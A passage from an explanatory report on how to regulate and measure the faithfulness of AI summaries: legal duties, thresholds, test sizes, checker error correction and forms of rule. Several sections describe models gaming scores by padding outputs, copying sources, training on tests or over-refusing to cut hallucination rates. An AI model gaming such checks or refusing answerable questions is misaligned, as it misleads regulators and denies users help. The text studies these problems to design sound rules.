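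The accuracy principle concerns factuality and applies to each person's data separately, so a low average error rate would not make up for the false story about the man in Norway. The article also sets no error threshold that OpenAI could cite. But the words "every reasonable step" leave room to argue about what is technically possible. Removing one false story from a model is harder than correcting a line in a database, and blocking a name has the drawback already seen with Baidu.

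Rules for professionals put the duty on the person who uses the output. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, issued guidance in June 2026 that requires human review and sets no error rate. This avoids the need to choose a metric, but the protection depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. Riehl needed up to an hour and a half to be sure that one summary was wrong, even with prior knowledge of the lawsuit. A solicitor who has to check many summaries that carefully may find it quicker to read the documents.

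## Could a required level of faithfulness be set, tested and enforced?

None of the laws, standards and rulings described so far sets a minimum level of faithfulness. Some researchers have proposed stricter duties for AI developers, mostly about truth in general, while others doubt that a fixed level makes sense. Any required level would need a test that distinguishes good systems from bad ones and that developers can't pass by making their products less useful.

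### Proposals for a duty

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make the broadest proposal in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They want the law to make providers of language models reduce "careless speech", meaning output that lacks appropriate care for truth. They worry less about obvious inventions than about subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone, which they expect to damage science, education and public debate over time. Providers would have to align their models with reliable sources, draw on a wider range of them, and report publicly on how they do it. The University of Oxford's summary of the paper, *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, adds that providers should build fact checking and confidence scores into outputs.

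This duty requires certain steps but sets no level of accuracy. A level would be hard to add, because Wachter and colleagues say the harms of careless speech are hard to measure. Output E, which omits the side effects, is probably the closest of the five drug trial outputs to what worries them, yet it gets full marks for faithfulness.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose a standard that is easier to test. It forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. It does not require proof of an intention to deceive. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. To establish negligence, an adjudicator could compare a system's output with what other systems built for similar purposes produce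 in the same situation. Mark Walters offered no such evidence against OpenAI. The comparison fails if every system in a field makes the same mistake, so Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could develop their own system to compare against.

The idea of negligence suits faithfulness errors well because negligence depends partly on what information the system had. A model that writes output B, which reverses the trial's finding, had the correct finding in its input. The chatbots that repeated the false hot-dog story are a harder case, since Evans and colleagues would usually excuse a falsehood that comes from a misleading source.

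Norman and colleagues want open, repeatable tests designed with experts. They compare published error rates to the side effects listed on a medicine label. They accept that experts are expensive, but companies can share expert-written tests and reuse them for each new generation of models, and the cost is tiny compared with the cost of training one.

### Is a threshold a value judgment?

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, are sceptical of fixed levels. They argue that anyone who assesses accuracy has to make four choices that depend on values as well as technical knowledge. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, but the same choices arise for a tool that summarises hospital records:

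- The metric. It determines whether some errors count for more than others.
- The balance between metrics. A tool that adds fewer unsupported claims may leave out more.
- The test data. If the test contains few records of patients with rare diseases, the result says little about them.
- The threshold. The tool could have to match an average doctor, the best doctor, or neither if a doctor will check its summaries anyway.

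They expect European standards to regulate the procedure and leave these choices to providers and, in the end, to the authorities. They conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" because high-risk systems vary so much.

That argument is convincing against one number for every high-risk system, but weaker against a number for a single task. Legislatures often make value judgments. Speed limits, for example, trade some safety for shorter journeys. A health ministry could decide that wrong doses matter more than wrong appointment times and set a separate limit for each. The argument does show that engineers on a standards committee shouldn't make such decisions alone, and that a limit for one task can't simply be applied to another.

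### Official control of truth, and free speech

A body that rules on the truth of AI output could become a censor. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests might capture the body, or that an honest body might entrench a mistaken consensus. They would therefore let AI systems express any view with suitable caveats. A system could say that the Earth is flat, for example, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They also want adjudicators to treat many rulings as provisional and keep re-examining them. These safeguards would help against honest mistakes, but a government that controls the adjudicators could ignore them. Rules on accuracy can easily become restrictions on opinion. For some services, China's testing standard counts serious conflict with mainstream opinion as inaccuracy.

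Wachter and colleagues reply that no one body, public or private, should be the arbiter of truth. The duty they propose concerns how a provider investigates and justifies claims, and would involve the public in decisions about contentious topics. In the Oxford summary, Mittelstadt adds that a few large companies risk gaining the power to decide which topics are off limits and which sources are reliable. Rejecting regulation therefore doesn't remove the problem of control, though people can switch chatbots much more easily than they can escape a law.

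A rule on faithfulness avoids most of this problem because the user chooses the source. A faithful summary of a flat-earth pamphlet says the pamphlet claims the Earth is flat, so the regulator doesn't need to decide whether the claim is true. The problem returns if the law also specifies the source, for example by requiring chatbots to follow government publications on disputed questions.

Free speech raises a separate objection, since people are normally allowed to say false things. Wachter and colleagues find no general duty to tell the truth in European human rights law. Speech can be limited when it conflicts with other rights, such as privacy or reputation, but most careless speech doesn't harm an identifiable person. They see more promise in product and liability law, and in the limits that courts accept on the freedom to conduct a business. For instance, the EU's top court has upheld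 restrictions on marketing alcoholic drinks as "easily digestible". A rule for products sold as reliable summarisers would similarly hold sellers to a claim about their product.

Evans and colleagues stress that their standards would apply to AI systems, not human speech. That distinction is harder to draw when people publish text written with AI. A rule limited to tools that are supposed to follow a source helps here too, because it doesn't affect a novelist or satirist who asks a chatbot to make something up.

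### How many outputs does a test need?

Suppose a health ministry requires that fewer than 1% of a tool's discharge summaries contain an unsupported claim. Experts check n randomly chosen summaries against the patients' records. If the true rate of unfaithful summaries is r, the chance of finding none is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1 - r)^n$$

If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 summaries is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A test of 300 summaries that finds no errors therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, if n outputs contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence is about 3/n.

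Rarer errors require much larger tests. Pieces Technologies advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. To show this, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Trained annotators in the study by Rashkin and colleagues needed more than four minutes per news summary. At four minutes each, 300,000 summaries would take 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person, and hospital records take longer to check than news articles.

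A test that allows no errors also fails many good systems. The table shows the chance of passing each of three tests. A system with a true error rate of 1% passes each one only about 5% of the time.

| Pass mark | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 300 outputs | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| At most 2 errors in 628 | 97% | 39% | 5% |
| At most 5 errors in 1,049 | over 99% | 57% | 5% |

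On the smallest test, a system with half the permitted error rate fails almost four times out of five. Larger tests are fairer to good systems but cost more. The ministry also has to limit retakes, because a system with a true error rate of 1% has nearly a two in three chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts are a realistic worry. Norman and colleagues describe a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined.

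These calculations assume the test outputs are independent and typical of real use. Three hundred summaries of one patient's record would be weak evidence of how faithfully the model summarizes other patients' records. Evans and colleagues think testers could imitate real users well enough in structured tasks such as customer service, but may struggle to do so for general conversation.

The experts also have to agree on what counts as an error. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, pairs of trained annotators disagreed on about one output in ten, so a 1% limit means little unless the rule includes detailed guidelines and a way to settle disputes.

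### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

The ministry could use an automatic checker to save labour. The checker in the earlier example catches 80% of unfaithful outputs and clears 95% of faithful ones, so a true rate of unfaithful outputs of 2% became a published rate of 6.5%.

Solving the earlier formula for the true rate corrects for this. With s as the share of unfaithful outputs caught and f as the share of faithful ones wrongly flagged,

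$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{published}} - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, this is (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 2%, the true rate. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade outputs, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human-labelled outputs to estimate the two error rates.

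Those estimates are the weak point. Suppose the ministry knows only that the checker clears somewhere between 93% and 97% of faithful outputs. The same published rate of 6.5% then gives very different results:

| Share of faithful outputs cleared | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 93% | −0.7%, which in practice means 0 |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 97% | 4.5% |

The ministry couldn't tell whether the tool was nearly perfect or had more than four times the permitted error rate. Even this much certainty about the checker requires people to label about 450 faithful outputs. Estimating the corrected rate to within half a percentage point would require them to label more than 12,000. Checking about 3,000 of the tool's summaries by hand would give the same precision without the checker.

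The 12,000 labels might be worth the cost if they could be used for many tools. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this works only if the checker makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model's outputs. That is doubtful, since GauntletScore wrongly flagged between 4% and 40% of supported claims, depending on the dataset. *Bias and Uncertainty* also warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close. If a checker catches 60% of unfaithful outputs (s) and flags 30% of faithful ones (f), a one-point error in the published rate becomes an error of more than three points in the corrected rate.

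The same paper considers an alternative, PPI++, that relies more on people. It starts with the error rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it if the checker flags a larger or smaller share of outputs in a bigger, unlabelled set. PPI++ gives a weak checker little weight, which limits both the harm it can do and the labelling it can save. For the checker in the example, the saving would be at most 18% of the human labelling. People therefore still have to do most of the measuring when errors are rare.

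### When the score becomes a target

If a score decides whether a company can sell its product, developers will train their models to raise that score. A model could meet a limit on the share of unsupported claims by using either of two tricks described earlier, padding its output with obviously true claims (which Evans and colleagues also warn about) or copying the source's first sentence. Counting omissions as well would catch the copying.

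Some automatic measures are even easier to fool. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) took summaries with known errors and added random sentences from the source. Although the errors remained, four of the six measures, including SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck, gave disproportionately high scores to the longer versions. In many cases, the score rose at least as much as it did when a person corrected the error. Adding stock phrases with no real content also raised many scores.

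GPT-4o-mini, which Ramprasad and Wallace prompted to act as a judge, resisted both tricks much better, but it sometimes favored a true summary over one that was faithful to the source. When they gave it encyclopedia articles altered to contain false claims, it rated a true summary that contradicted the article above one that followed it in 3% of cases. With the original articles, it preferred the unsupported summary only 0.2% of the time. A developer could exploit this weakness by training a model to add well-known facts like the one in output D.

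A model can also avoid errors by refusing to answer. In a small test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed models to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a hallucination rate of 0%, but they refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. A rule that limited only the hallucination rate would reward this, so it would also need a cap on unnecessary refusals, like the one in the Chinese standard.

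Norman and colleagues want open tests so that outsiders can verify the results, but developers can train on published tests. A regulator could publish the method and some sample documents, and keep the official test documents secret until the test is over.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to guess because of how ordinary benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting uncertainty. So a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that even WildBench, which gives partial credit, may score "I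 don't know" below an answer with minor hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues don't think that a few extra hallucination tests would solve this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Each question would come with a stated confidence level t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. "I don't know" would still score zero. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

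$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Summaries raise the same issue, because leaving out a doubtful claim is a way of saying "I don't know". A test that rewards coverage and ignores unsupported claims encourages models to include everything they can. Counting only unsupported claims encourages them to leave out too much, since, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. A regulator could combine the two measures by giving a point for each important fact and deducting several for each unsupported claim. If the deduction were nine points, one unsupported claim would cancel out nine important facts. The size of the deduction is a value judgment of the kind that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe.

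Developers could probably train models to suit whatever penalty a regulator chose. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments tested question answering, so the effect on summaries still needs testing.

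### Three forms of rule

A law could require providers to disclose how faithful their systems are, to reach a minimum level on a particular task, or to keep testing and reviewing outputs. A measure of faithfulness would have to meet different requirements for each of these rules.

| | Disclosure | Minimum level | Testing and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the measure must do | Give a result that buyers can interpret and others can reproduce | Distinguish systems just above the limit from those just below it | Find errors in time to correct them |
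| Is an automatic checker enough? | Yes, if the provider also publishes its error rates | No | Only if people read what it flags |
| Easiest way to evade the rule | Test on easy documents | Train for the test, copy or refuse | Do the tests but ignore the results |

**Disclosure** places the fewest demands on the measure. The AI Act will require disclosure for high-risk systems, and the Pieces settlement requires it if the company advertises a figure. A useful statement for a hospital might read: "Two doctors compared 1,050 discharge summaries with the patients' records. They found unsupported claims in 21 (2.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.0%) and important omissions in 60. The tool declined to summarise 15 other records." The statement would also name the model version and describe the hospitals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting metrics separately because a combined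 score hides which errors the provider considered important.

If a provider uses an automatic checker instead of doctors, other people must be able to run the same version. Otherwise, an update to the checker could change the result even though the tool is the same. Disclosure also depends on buyers being able to understand the figures and choose another product, which a hospital may be able to do but its patients usually can't.

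**A minimum level** is the most demanding option. It is realistic only where people can agree on what counts as an error and errors are common enough to measure. Doses, drug names and allergies in discharge summaries are good candidates. Two pharmacists will rarely disagree about whether a summary gives the same dose as the record, though they may well disagree about whether it fairly describes a patient's progress. The standard would have to allow some errors, because models can make mistakes even about text in their prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts.

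The regulator must also check that the measure suits the profession. Norman and colleagues used automatic hallucination metrics to score answers to medical questions from a doctor and from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The doctor scored as considerably more prone to hallucination, mainly because one metric counted many more factual claims in the doctor's answers (14.9, against 5.0 in the chatbot's). The doctor also cited no sources, since doctors don't usually cite them when talking to patients. If a legal limit had been based on those metrics, the doctor could have failed it while the chatbot passed.

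The rule also has to specify whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the whole interval around it. If the limit for the tool in the sample statement were 2.5%, its measured rate of 2.0% would pass, but its true rate could be as high as 3.0%. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit protects patients better and gives providers a reason to pay for larger tests. The regulator also has to know that the system on sale is the one that passed. Evans and colleagues know of no general technical way to verify this from outside. They suggest occasional audits, with providers losing their certification if they are caught using a different system.

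**A duty to test and review** makes the best use of imperfect checkers. Imagine that a hospital's tool writes 1,000 summaries, 20 of them unfaithful, and the hospital runs the same checker as before. It flags 16 of the unfaithful summaries and 49 faithful ones. Staff read these 65 closely instead of all 1,000. If they correct all 16 unfaithful ones, four remain, and the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. This works even if the hospital doesn't know the exact error rate. Evans and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for adjudication, which starts with cheap checks and moves to a full investigation only when the result is very uncertain.

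The checker can also reveal changes over time. If it normally flags 6.5% of summaries but flags 10% after a software update, the hospital should find out why. The cause might be harmless, such as a new writing style that the checker handles badly. People should also read a random sample of the summaries the checker clears, because otherwise nobody would notice errors it always misses.

Enforcing this duty is harder than enforcing a numerical standard, because a provider can keep perfect records of its tests without changing anything. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, although authorities can check it later and impose fines of up to €15 million. An inspector could ask for the errors found in the past year and what the provider did about each one, then check a fresh sample of outputs. Reviewers may also grow careless when three out of four flagged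 summaries are fine. The inspector could test for this by adding summaries with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.
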